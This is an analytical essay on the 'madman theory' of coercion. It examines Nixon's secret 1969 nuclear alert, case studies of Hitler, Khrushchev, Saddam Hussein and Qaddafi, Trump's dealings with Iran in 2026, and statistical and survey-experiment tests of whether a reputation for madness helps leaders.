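Few people knew what the alert was for. The senior commanders who carried it out received no explanation, and the Pentagon told its press officers to say only that "we do not comment on readiness tests". Strategic Air Command officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces questions that Laird's staff prepared for a meeting on 20 October, including whether Moscow or Hanoi had noticed anything and whether the risks were manageable. On 6 November, a week after the alert ended, Wheeler complained to Laird that he could not judge its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown".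 He suggested that next time the two of them and the senior commanders should know the objectives.

Kissinger did confide in Haldeman, whose diary entry for 17 October, quoted by Burr and Kimball, says Kissinger told him he had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way worldwide to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Haldeman wrote the entry at the time, so it is a much better source than his memoir. The public learned nothing until the journalist Seymour Hersh described the episode in 1983, and the main Pentagon file came out only in 2002, eight years after the National Security Archive requested it.

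### Vietnam or China

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, agree with Burr and Kimball that Nixon meant to frighten Moscow and Hanoi into ending the war. The State Department's official documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, finds "no definitive explanation" for the alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, and offers a second possibility, that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Its editors can't have missed much for lack of access, since the State Department's *Sources*, an essay on the volume's research, lists Nixon's and Kissinger's papers, the telephone transcripts and Wheeler's files among the collections they used.

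The China explanation is quite plausible. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, and American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Kissinger never plainly mentioned the alert in his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China. Nixon told *Time* in 1985 that he had needed to let the Soviets know he would not tolerate such an attack.

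The documents from 1969 still support the Vietnam explanation better than the China one. Kissinger's request mentioned 1 November, the deadline for Hanoi, which had no obvious relevance to China. He had already suggested a nuclear alert that summer as part of Duck Hook. The Navy followed ships bound for Haiphong, and White House staff filed the intelligence reports on Soviet reactions with their Vietnam papers. Moscow and Beijing opened border talks on 20 October, so Nixon would have had less reason to send up nuclear-armed bombers a week later if he had been worried only about China. The evidence for the China explanation is largely circumstantial or based on later recollections, and a statesman looking back would surely rather remember protecting China than failing to frighten Hanoi. Nixon may have had both aims.

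If China was the main reason for the alert, the alert is weak evidence about madman theory, because a government can warn a rival not to attack a third country without seeming mad.

### Where the strategy broke down

Nixon had told Hanoi what he wanted and by when, so conveying the threat was not the main difficulty. The North Vietnamese still made no concession. They may have doubted that he would attack, or they may have thought the war worth the punishment, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

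With Moscow, the strategy ran into trouble much earlier. Officials designed the alert to be noticeable but unthreatening, which was poorly suited to imitating a madman. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, the armed forces also fought, manipulated or ignored some presidential orders and carried out others more vigorously than the White House had asked, when that suited their own interests. Wheeler dropped the shadowing of Soviet ships to save money, until Kissinger and his assistant Alexander Haig had it restored. The activity the Soviets could see therefore partly reflected Pentagon routine and budgets.

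The Soviets noticed at least some of the alert. Wheeler reported that their navy had spotted American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, and on 21 October Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course. But the CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of "acute concern", and no mention of the alert in Soviet diplomacy or the press.

There is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow saw the alert as a sign of madness. The National Security Archive could not establish whether the Soviets connected it with Vietnam. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister at the time, later said that the Americans put their forces on alert so often that it was hard to know what it meant. Nixon had not said publicly that he had lost patience, and an unexplained burst of military activity could just as well have been an exercise.

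Even a frightened Moscow would have had to press Hanoi, and Hanoi would have had to listen. The indirect route needed four things to go right: the Soviets had to notice the alert, link it to Vietnam, fear it enough to act, and then succeed with an ally that had its own plans. If each had two chances in three, a generous guess, the whole would work about one time in five. Kissinger's own estimates were in the same region. A footnote that the State Department's editors attached to Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* quotes two telephone calls he made on 20 October, apparently about the alert. At 11:10 he gave it a 30 percent chance, and at 12:30 a 10 percent chance, adding that "it has no business succeeding, but it may". (A fall of 20 points in 80 minutes suggests that he was not calculating very closely.)

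Secrecy also meant that Nixon had not used another of Ellsberg's techniques, pledging his reputation. He could let the alert lapse without embarrassment, and the Soviets could presumably see that. The alert ended on 30 October, two days before the deadline, although Moscow had done nothing he wanted. Any lesson the Soviets drew was probably that they could safely ignore him.

Common Dreams' *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005) reports a more basic objection from Sagan and Suri, that the plan relied on a rational reply to a show of irrationality. The objection seems hasty as a criticism of the logic, because every version of madman theory assumes a target calm enough to weigh the danger and give in, as Ellsberg's bank teller was. It is much stronger as a warning about practice, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, might have answered with an alert of his own. Acharya and Grillo's defense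 motive would have given him a reason, since a leader who expects his opponent to feign madness may act tough to discourage it.

### The risk of an accident

The alert coincided with High Heels, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war by sending one another practice orders. In a document from the National Security Archive, a Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that people in past exercises had sometimes sent messages on the wrong circuit or without the prefix that marked them as practice. If the Soviets intercepted an order to use nuclear weapons while they could also see real ships moving, bombers standing down and radios going silent, they might conclude that an attack was coming. The exercise traffic could also delay real reports of how the Soviets were reacting.

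Laird wanted to postpone the alert until the High Heels exercise was over. Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area. The Pentagon also decided against extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border because of the risk of an incident. These precautions probably helped, and no accident appears in the declassified papers discussed here. But the nuclear-armed flights over Alaska went ahead, less than two years after the Thule crash had led the Air Force to stop them.

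The alert was more dangerous because commanders did not know its purpose, so they could not easily tell whether the other side had misread it or when to stop. Sagan and Suri call the result "the worst of all worlds", because the alert was both dangerous and ineffective. Schelling's climber frightens his companion by stepping towards the edge, but Nixon took a similar risk without being sure that the Soviets were paying attention.

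### The case that it had some effect

The best evidence that the alert had an effect on Vietnam is that Dobrynin asked to see Nixon while it was under way. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records Kissinger's hope that this was a "big break" on the war, but Burr and Kimball find no change in Moscow's policy on Vietnam or in Hanoi's position at the Paris talks.

The madman strategy is easier to defend in the case of China. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it opened talks with Beijing during the alert. In *On China*, published some 40 years later, Kissinger wrote that uncertainty about the American response had been a main reason for Soviet delay. If so, unpredictability worked, though as deterrence, which is the easier task. The timing weakens the case for the alert itself, however, because the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport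 on 11 September to calm the dispute, a month before the first bomber stood down.

Papers that remain closed may also contain evidence of an effect. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency based much of their reporting on intercepted Soviet communications, and censors have removed most of it. From the CIA's list of possible responses, censors have released only the reversal in the Red Sea. Soviet leaders may also have worried more than they showed.

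A single episode with no comparison case cannot settle such questions. It is stronger evidence that a sane president with a cautious Pentagon, an anti-war movement and a wish for secrecy will struggle to look mad than it is of how an adversary would respond to one who succeeded. Moscow apparently never thought Nixon was mad, so the episode does not show whether it would have given in if it had. Kissinger was not discouraged. The National Security Archive notes that he followed the madman strategy again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, in Nixon's absence.

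## Case studies of other leaders thought to be mad

Nixon apparently never convinced Moscow that he was mad. McManus chose four leaders whose opponents did think they were mad, one for each type in her scheme, and traced what opposing officials said about them in public and in private. She describes this as a probe of whether her theory is plausible, and four cases can't establish much more than that.

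### Hitler and the Sudetenland

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. British officials had been calling him mad for some time. On 3 September Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man, "and he is half mad". Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin, thought Hitler might have "crossed the border-line of insanity".

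In McManus's terms, Chamberlain and Henderson thought Hitler had extreme preferences, not that he acted at random. After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told the cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity", but he was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war. Henderson complained that Hitler's "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless".

Chamberlain also believed, or at least hoped, that those preferences were limited. Hitler had assured him that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want to rule other peoples. In late September Chamberlain told his inner circle that he thought Hitler was telling the truth. Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands at Munich the same month.

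Chamberlain may have overstated his trust in Hitler because he needed his colleagues' approval. McManus accepts this, but argues that Chamberlain would not have needed to exaggerate unless the people he was persuading cared about the limits of Hitler's ambitions. That seems a fair inference about the cabinet, though a weaker one about Chamberlain himself. The British also greatly feared the German armed forces, and a sane aggressor with the same forces might have got the same deal.

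Hitler's assurance was false, and it worked only once. He occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and Britain declared war when he attacked Poland that September. So the kind of madness that McManus rates most useful helped Hitler only while he seemed to have a single grievance.

### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to settle the status of West Berlin. If they did not, he said, he would sign a treaty with East Germany that ended Western military access to the city, which could mean war.

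John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said in 1956 that earlier Soviet leaders were mostly "the chess-playing type", while Khrushchev was often drunk and capable of acting without thinking of the consequences. But Western officials did not think he was indifferent to war. Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, called him "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War. Western officials feared he might lose his temper if they defied him, but hardly anyone expected him to attack without provocation.

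The British wanted to accommodate Khrushchev by recognising East Germany and negotiating a new access agreement. President Eisenhower refused because he thought backing down would gravely damage America's reputation. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

The contrast between London and Washington fits McManus's view that a hot temper sways only opponents who cannot tolerate much risk. But the British also thought war was more likely than the Americans did, so the contrast may not be due to risk tolerance alone.

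By 1959 some Americans suspected that Khrushchev's volatility was an act. A State Department report that March argued that his mood swings were strategic, and Nixon, then vice president, came home from Moscow in July with the same impression. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, therefore treat Berlin as a case in which his threats were not believed. They argue that nobody could believe he would deliberately start a nuclear war over the city, especially while the United States had far more nuclear weapons. This is probably too simple. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, called Khrushchev's performance "all bluff" but warned in the same conversation that he might overplay his hand. Eisenhower also took part in planning for a war over Berlin, although governments plan even for dangers they think remote.

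### Saddam Hussein

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States forced Iraq to let United Nations inspectors dismantle its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein drove the inspectors out in 1998, and from 2001 George W. Bush's administration worked to remove him.

British defence intelligence described Saddam in November 2002 as "a judicious political calculator, who is by no means irrational". It also said that he liked taking risks, wanted ever more power and hoped to be remembered alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin. In August 2002, a State Department report had warned that he might rather go down fighting than concede. Bush called him a "madman" and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". McManus infers that Washington saw him as a calculating man with extreme preferences about everything.

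Saddam readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but the United States still invaded a few months later, partly because American officials expected him to challenge them again whatever he agreed to.

The Clinton administration had dealt with the same man and thought it could contain him. Its intelligence agencies judged that he cared most about keeping his regime alive, and noted that others had deterred him before. This comparison supports McManus's argument better than the invasion alone does, because the leader stays the same while the perception of him changes. But there were other changes, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the arrival of officials keener on intervention.

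Much of the evidence about Bush's officials comes from memoirs they wrote after the war. By then it was clear that the weapons programmes had not been active, which gave the officials good reason to stress Saddam's character. The intelligence assessments of 2002 are more reliable on this point.

### Qaddafi

Muammar Qaddafi of Libya sponsored terrorist attacks and claimed the Gulf of Sidra, a large bay on the Libyan coast, as territorial waters. As early as 1977, State Department officials were considering whether he "may have finally gone totally insane". Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, repeated a rumor that an incurable venereal disease gave Qaddafi bouts of madness, and according to a press leak, the CIA thought he took hallucinogenic drugs. Officials also believed he had a coherent and very ambitious goal, to unify the Islamic world, so McManus does not present him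 as a pure case of a leader who fails to weigh consequences.

Reagan sent the Navy into the gulf. In April 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, he ordered air strikes on Libya. One target was a barracks that contained Qaddafi's home, and the White House had a statement ready in case he died, calling his death "a fortunate by-product of our act of self-defense". McManus infers that officials had given up trying to influence Qaddafi and wanted him gone. But in public Reagan said the strikes would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior", and incentives would be pointless with a man who ignores consequences.

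Qaddafi survived and stayed in power for another 25 years. In the early 2000s he renounced terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, so either he had changed or the officials who thought him beyond influence had misjudged him.

### Why one obsession works best, and what else could explain the outcomes

McManus rates extreme preferences on a single issue as the most useful kind of madness, and the earlier inequality, (p − q)D > c, helps show why. Chamberlain thought p, the chance of war if he refused, was close to 1, and he hoped q, the chance of war if he agreed, was close to 0. Eisenhower thought p was well below 1 and c, the cost of giving in, was very high. Bush's officials thought q was high because they expected Saddam to come back for more. Reagan's officials apparently saw little difference between p and q when dealing with Qaddafi.

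Differences in military power would produce much the same pattern. Hitler and Khrushchev had powerful armed forces, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi were weak and faced the United States. McManus replies that fear of Saddam becoming stronger was a reason to attack him early, and that Washington would have tolerated more from both Saddam and Qaddafi if it had not thought them mad. Both replies are plausible, but her cases include no strong leader whom opponents thought mad about everything and no weak leader whom they thought mad about a single issue, so the cases can't separate the effect of perceived madness from the effect of power.

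The four leaders also used different methods. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands and threatened war, while Saddam and Qaddafi acted first and then tried to deter a response. McManus argues that acting first should have helped Saddam and Qaddafi, because it left the United States to start the fighting, so their failure supports her account.

A government may also call a leader mad because it already intends to attack him. Reagan called Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East" on 9 April 1986, five days before the US air strikes on Libya. McManus reduces this problem by using private and earlier remarks where she can, but officials have audiences in private too, such as Chamberlain's cabinet.

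The choice of cases is another weakness. McManus picked leaders she already knew had a reputation for madness, in crises with good archives, and all four were dictators. She also knew how each crisis had ended, which makes it easier to find a label that fits the outcome. If Britain had gone to war in 1938, Henderson's remark that "megalomania" drove Hitler would have been good evidence for classifying him with Saddam.

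### Three ways to fail

Seitz and Talmadge are more pessimistic about madman tactics than McManus. They argue that these tactics usually fail, because the target misses the message, disbelieves it, or believes it but doubts that giving in would bring peace.

Khrushchev, like Nixon with his secret alert, had trouble making his threats clear. During the first Berlin crisis he moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city to frighten Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them until much later. In 1961 he ordered the building and testing of the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear device ever made. It exploded in late October, after he had given up on his demands and walled off West Berlin.

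Disbelief is common because leaders acquire their reputations early and can't suddenly convince others that they are mad. Allies and advisers add to the disbelief. When President Truman suggested in 1950 that he might use nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington four days later and eventually got a promise that Truman would consult him first. In 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and within months his defense secretary, James Mattis, said in Seoul that the American goal "is not war".

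North Korea also illustrates the lack of assurance. Seitz and Talmadge think its leader, Kim Jong Un, probably feared that any concession would leave him weaker and facing larger demands. They admit that nobody can prove this. Kim had wanted nuclear weapons for reasons that had little to do with Trump's manner, and he might have refused a steady president too.

Their account is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as an estimate of how often they do. They take their readings of Saddam and Qaddafi from McManus, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. They also leave out Hitler in 1938, the one clear success among McManus's cases.

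### The assurance dilemma

The steps a leader takes to make a threat more credible can also make the target less likely to believe a promise not to punish. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. He thinks it helps explain why American threats have worked only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, despite the country's power.

It may seem odd that a target would expect punishment after complying, since punishing costs the threatener something too. Pauly gives several reasons, each with a remedy:

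- The target may face several demands at once, so that it meets one and suffers for another. The coercer can tie a separate punishment to each demand.
- Several states may be threatening the target, and satisfying one may not stop the rest. The coercer can show that it controls the others.
- By complying, the target may reveal past misconduct and so invite new threats. The coercer can disclose beforehand what it already knows.

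Governments seem to neglect these remedies. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in American national security strategies since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He thinks an assurance doesn't have to be perfect, because a target will accept some risk of being punished anyway to avoid something worse. In an earlier article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), he used the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme as an example of assurance working.

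McManus's leader with a single obsession partly escapes the dilemma, because the obsession that makes his threat believable also suggests where he will stop.

### Trump and Iran in 2026

Trump has tried to seem unpredictable. Foreign Policy's *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* (2025) reports that in his first campaign he presented himself as willing to be a little bit crazy. His first term gave Iran mixed evidence that he would carry out his threats and reason to doubt that he would keep his promises. In May 2018 he left the 2015 nuclear agreement, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. In June 2019 he ordered an air strike and cancelled it at the last minute, but in January 2020 he had an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, killed. Seitz and Talmadge wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see why Iran would ever make another deal with him.

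Iran did negotiate, however. According to Ghosh's April 2026 column, *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not*, Iranian envoys meeting the Americans in Oman that February offered to cap uranium enrichment below the level the 2015 agreement allowed. The talks were due to resume the following week, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

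In April Trump threatened to "end a whole civilisation", then announced a two-week ceasefire while Iran was still defiant, as Chakraborty reported in the *Indian Express*. The United States also blockaded Iran's ports. The two sides held talks in Islamabad and reached a preliminary deal in June. Under the draft terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to an Associated Press report, WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran had restricted the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil, since the war began, and the deal was also meant to reopen it.

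Trump said he could resume military action if he was dissatisfied with how Iran carried out the deal, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'*. On 10 July, after new clashes in the Gulf, he declared the ceasefire over but agreed to keep talking. Iran's chief negotiator promised an "all-out defence" if Washington betrayed the deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump: US agrees to Iran talks, ceasefire over* (2026). By late July, Oman and Qatar were trying to broker a compromise over the strait, while Iran still insisted that ships use a route it controlled, according to Eichner and Ben Ari's *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (2026).

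About two months of relative quiet ended in mid-November with an exchange of strikes, according to UA.News' *Trump considers resuming strikes on Iran after New Year*, a summary of a report in *The Hill*. Trump's statements varied that month. El Balad's *ترامب*, an Arabic news report, said that on the 15th he declared the United States no longer needed a deal. On the 21st he wanted a permanent one, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп має намір укласти з Іраном безстрокову угоду*. A day later Fox News reported that he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if the talks failed, a threat that Yeni Safak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal* relayed. In late November the blockade was still in place and the indirect talks had produced no final agreement.

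McManus told Chakraborty in April that Trump's conduct could make him seem unpredictable and indifferent to the consequences of war. She thought this could make his threats more credible but his commitments to peace less credible, which might partly explain why Iran "dragged its feet" in the negotiations. She had been more hopeful in 2019, when she wrote that a reputation for madness could help Trump against Iran if he showed that it had limits and stopped advertising it. Ghosh goes further and argues that after the February strikes nobody in Tehran's security establishment doubted Trump's willingness to use force. He thinks Trump therefore did not need the madman act to make his threats credible, and that it made his assurances even harder to believe.

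Ghosh is probably right about force in general, but the argument may not hold for the most extreme threats. Iran could be sure that Trump would bomb it again and still doubt that he would destroy a civilisation, particularly after he offered a ceasefire instead. A Fortune commentary (2026) published a month before the war argued that acting like a madman works only when it is rare, and that people can start to ignore constant public threats.

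People who think unpredictability works have mostly argued from cases other than Iran. Trump claimed in 2019 that an approach others had called "crazy" brought North Korea to the bargaining table, and Bessent, his Treasury secretary, made the argument in defense of tariff policy. Talmadge and Seitz reply that the trade concessions Trump has won, such as those from Britain, owe more to America's economic strength. In Iran's case, the best evidence that unpredictability works would be the June deal, since Iran agreed to terms on its uranium and on the strait within months of Trump's wildest threat.

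The deal is weak evidence that Trump's reputation moved Iran, though, because by June Iran had also suffered a bombing campaign and a blockade, either of which could have moved it on its own. Iran had offered limits on enrichment before the war started, and reopening the strait would only undo a step it had taken because of the war. It was also getting sanctions relief in return. Iran's resistance has other possible causes too. An American official quoted by Ghosh blamed the Revolutionary Guards, who told Iran's own negotiators that they did not speak for the Guards.

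Iran's position fits Pauly's account of why targets expect punishment even if they comply. It faced demands over both uranium and shipping, and both Israel and the United States had attacked it, so a bargain with Washington over one issue might not have protected it. The June terms were lopsided, because Trump could quickly withdraw a sanctions waiver but Iran would need time to enrich its diluted uranium again. In November Trump said he wanted a permanent agreement in case a future president was incompetent, but Iran had more reason to worry about Trump himself, who had already abandoned the 2015 agreement.

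## Statistical and experimental tests with human leaders

McManus's four case studies could not separate the effects of a reputation for madness from those of military weakness, because the two leaders who did worst had both. With many more leaders, a researcher can compare those thought mad with others of similar strength. McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019) was the first study to test madman theory statistically on many cases. She found that a reputation for madness was mostly harmful, whereas survey experiments have found some benefit.

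### Counting the word "crazy"

McManus used newspapers to estimate what governments thought of one another from 1986 to 2010, since nobody can go back and ask them. Her research assistants searched a news archive, LexisNexis, for articles from those years in which "leader", "president" or "prime minister" appeared within five words of certain adjectives. "Crazy", "insane" and "irrational" counted as signs of madness. The assistants also recorded words such as "unpredictable", "erratic" and "resolute", but McManus treated these separately as signs of unpredictability or resolve. Her main results therefore concern leaders whom people called mad, not those described only as unpredictable.

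Her *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"* gives the coding rules. The assistants counted an adjective if it described the leader, his policies or his government, and they counted a quotation again each time another newspaper repeated it. They left out descriptions of a leader's speeches and anything he said about himself. A leader's own claim to be a little crazy, like the one Trump made in his first campaign, would not count, but someone else's agreement would.

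Some articles gave a journalist's own opinion or passed on what officials believed. In 1994 the *Sunday Times* reported that some officials thought North Korean president Kim Il-Sung was insane and had "little grasp of reality". Other articles quoted politicians with an interest in the matter. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Shamir called Saddam Hussein "this crazy man" while arguing that it would be dangerous to let much of Iraq's army survive.

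Raw counts would make American presidents look maddest because newspapers write about them so much. McManus therefore divided each leader's count by the number of articles a typical leader of that kind of country would attract in a year. She estimates that leading the United States adds about 44,600 articles a year and that a permanent seat on the UN Security Council adds about 6,500. To use invented figures, if newspapers call two leaders crazy 20 times each, but one would normally get 50,000 articles and the other 5,000, the second leader's score is ten times the first's.

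She had a good reason not to divide by the coverage each leader actually received. If Saddam got more coverage because people thought he was mad, dividing by that coverage would have understated his reputation for madness.

Most leaders scored zero. McManus split the rest into slight and strong reputations. In her main dataset, where each observation covers one leader's dealings with another in a given year, 12 percent of the leaders have a slight reputation and 0.5 percent have a strong one.

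### Who gets called mad

McManus also found that a long time in office and a recent habit of starting military disputes both predict a strong reputation for madness. A leader's age, education and military service make no clear difference, and neither does running a personal dictatorship.

Leaders of democracies were more likely than other leaders to get a slight reputation for madness, but not more likely to get a strong one. This is a little surprising, since the newspapers were all in English and their writers might have reserved the word for foreign dictators. Perhaps the reason is that opposition politicians and columnists in a democracy are free to call the prime minister insane. If so, some slight reputations reflect insults from domestic critics more than the beliefs of foreign governments.

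Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that researchers cannot use press descriptions to distinguish media rhetoric from what decision-makers believe. He also thinks "mad" is too coarse a label, since Hitler, Khrushchev and Saddam each seemed irrational to some observers in different ways. To study how such beliefs form, he showed survey respondents profiles of leaders and asked them to judge how rational each one was. This method measures beliefs directly, but in survey respondents rather than foreign ministers.

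McManus expects a leader with one obsession to do well and a leader who is extreme about everything to do badly, but the coarse newspaper count puts both under "crazy". If her typology is right, the statistics average a helpful kind of madness with harmful kinds, and the result depends on which kind the press notices more.

### Mad leaders as targets

McManus first asked whether a leader's reputation for madness strengthens general deterrence, which means discouraging other states from starting disputes. Schelling's argument implies that it should, because states would be reluctant to provoke a leader who might retaliate even if doing so harmed the leader's own country.

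She used a standard dataset of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Her 62,384 observations cover pairs of states with a realistic prospect of conflict. The chance that the first state's leader starts a dispute with the second's in any one year is about 0.7 percent.

Leaders with strong reputations for madness were nearly six times as likely to be targets as leaders with none, and leaders with slight reputations were about 1.4 times as likely. These comparisons control for each side's military power, system of government and recent record of starting disputes, and for the distance between the two countries. So the gap does not arise simply because leaders seen as mad run weak countries or have just attacked someone.

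McManus (2020) corrected *Crazy Like a Fox?* after finding a mistake in how she had coded relative military power, and recalculated all her results. The estimated chances of being targeted barely changed, and the statistical evidence for a small penalty from a slight reputation for madness became slightly stronger.

The penalty for a strong reputation for madness stayed large when McManus adjusted for region and year, removed all quotations, used only non-American newspapers, or dropped the English-speaking Western countries. It also held when she matched leaders who had any reputation for madness with leaders who had none but were similar in other ways, such as years in office and their country's recent disputes.

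Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A government that plans to attack a leader has a reason to call him a madman first, and newspapers will print it. McManus measured each leader's reputation in the year before the dispute, which helps when a conflict starts suddenly. It helps less when a confrontation lasts for years, as Iraq's did, because the same quarrel may have produced both the reputation and the later attack. When she included only pairs of states that had had a dispute in the previous 15 years, the estimated effect of a strong reputation fell by about two fifths but was still clear. Some of the original effect therefore probably reflects old enmity.

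Saddam also appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the result. None of them is influential enough on its own to cause concern by the usual rule of thumb, but they come largely from one long conflict between Iraq and a coalition. Strong reputations for madness are so rare that the statistics inevitably depend on a few famous men, including one from the case studies.

Even so, the finding counts against the idea that seeming mad deters opponents. The difference is nearly sixfold in the opposite direction, so earlier hostility would have to have a large effect to hide a real deterrent benefit.

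### When a mad leader issues the challenge

McManus's other test is closer to what Nixon was attempting. It examines whether the target responds with force after a leader starts a dispute. Targets did so in about 42 percent of the 759 disputes she studied.

Targets were about 40 percent more likely to respond militarily when the challenger had a strong reputation for madness than when he had none. In an otherwise average dispute, the chance of a military response rose from roughly four in ten to nearly six in ten. A slight reputation for madness made no clear difference.

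This result is much weaker than the first. Only about 15 of the 759 challengers had strong reputations, so reasonable changes to the analysis can alter the result, and the effect shrank or disappeared in several of McManus's own checks. When she ignored quotations and counted only what journalists wrote in their own words, the effect fell by half and could have been due to chance. It disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years. On a continuous scale of madness, the effect depended on the most extreme one percent of cases, and after she removed six disputes, what remained could have been due to chance.

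In the check that bears most directly on madman theory, McManus reran the analysis on the 491 disputes in which the challenger wanted to change the status quo. These disputes are the natural place to look for successful compellence because the target has something to concede. The estimate changed sign, suggesting less resistance to leaders with strong reputations for madness. However, the margin of error includes both a large benefit and a large harm, so the result is not evidence that madness works, but the overall finding of harm can't be said to apply to these disputes either.

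McManus (2017), a blog post about an earlier working-paper version of the study, reported the opposite result, that targets were less likely to respond with force when the challenger seemed mad. Even then, McManus concluded that leaders could not often use such a reputation to great advantage. Since the two versions found effects in opposite directions, the safest reading is that the effect in crises is small or varies a lot from case to case.

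Her figures for resolve are another reason for caution, because leaders with a strong reputation for resolve also seem to have met more armed resistance when they started disputes, though the evidence for this is thin. Perceived madness would not explain that resistance. Perhaps leaders with either reputation start disputes that matter more to their targets, in which case some of the resistance has little to do with the leader's state of mind.

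When leaders with strong reputations for madness were the targets in these disputes, they answered with force only about half as often as other targets did. If that is right, leaders whom the press called mad were more restrained than their image, and opponents were sensible to discount it. Part of the pattern probably comes from Iraq again, because one country that doesn't respond to a coalition counts as many targets that didn't respond. When McManus counted each target only once in each dispute, the difference shrank and could have been due to chance.

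The absence of a military response is also a rough measure of success, because a target that ignores a threat counts the same as one that hands over a province. The data also leave out opponents who give way quietly before anyone has made an open threat, which would hide some of the madman's best results. McManus tried a statistical model that accounts for how disputes arise, and the estimated harm grew. This is only mildly reassuring, because such models depend heavily on their assumptions.

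The most important gap is that few of these threats, unlike nuclear threats, could have brought ruin on the state that carried them out. A state that sends a patrol boat into disputed waters takes a limited risk, so its neighbour can believe the threat without thinking anyone mad. According to madman theory, a reputation for madness should help most when a sane leader's threat would be least believable, and such threats were rare between 1986 and 2010.

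### Military power and the commitment problem

McManus suspected that targets resist mad leaders because they do not trust such leaders to stop after a concession. She could not observe that distrust, so she tested for it indirectly. A powerful leader can do more damage if he makes further demands, so his promise of restraint matters more. If distrust drives the resistance, a reputation for madness should therefore hurt strong states more than weak ones.

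Her coding mistake mattered most in this test because it affected the variable the test depends on. The correction changed her advice to leaders considering the madman strategy. It now seems to benefit only leaders who are militarily weak and have a slight reputation for madness. She finds that such a reputation makes resistance less likely when the challenger holds less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

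The table converts McManus's corrected estimates into approximate chances that the target answers with force in an otherwise average dispute, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The conversion is rough, and she did not publish it.

| Challenger's share of the two states' power | No reputation | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 percent | 40 | 40 | 65 |

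A weak leader whom people think slightly mad meets less than half the usual resistance. A strong leader gains nothing from the same reputation, and meets much more resistance if people think him very mad. McManus's explanation predicts this pattern, but the bottom right figure rests on a handful of disputes, and the benefit to weak leaders is also uncertain.

Another explanation fits the top row at least as well. A weak state's threats are hard to believe, so madness makes them much more credible, which raises p in the earlier inequality, the chance of harm if the target refuses. A strong state's threats are already believable, so madness adds little to them and mainly makes its promises less credible, which raises q, the chance of harm even if the target complies. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma with madness added, and it suggests that American presidents are among the leaders least likely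 to benefit from the strategy.

In general deterrence, the penalty for seeming mad grows as the leader gets weaker, the opposite of what McManus predicted. She suggests that distrust of future promises may matter more between states already in conflict. Other states may also find a weak madman both alarming and easy to attack, as Washington apparently found Qaddafi. The commitment problem therefore plausibly explains why crises go badly for strong leaders with a reputation for madness, but it cannot fully explain why mad leaders attract attacks.

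### Experiments

An experiment avoids reverse causation. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to read about a mad leader or a normal one, so nobody has called the leader mad to justify attacking him. However, respondents lose nothing if they guess wrong, and most have never had to decide whether to risk a war.

In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found clearer support for madman theory than most earlier researchers had. He found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage in bargaining with a foreign adversary. But it also did the leader significant harm at home, which he argues can erode the advantage abroad.

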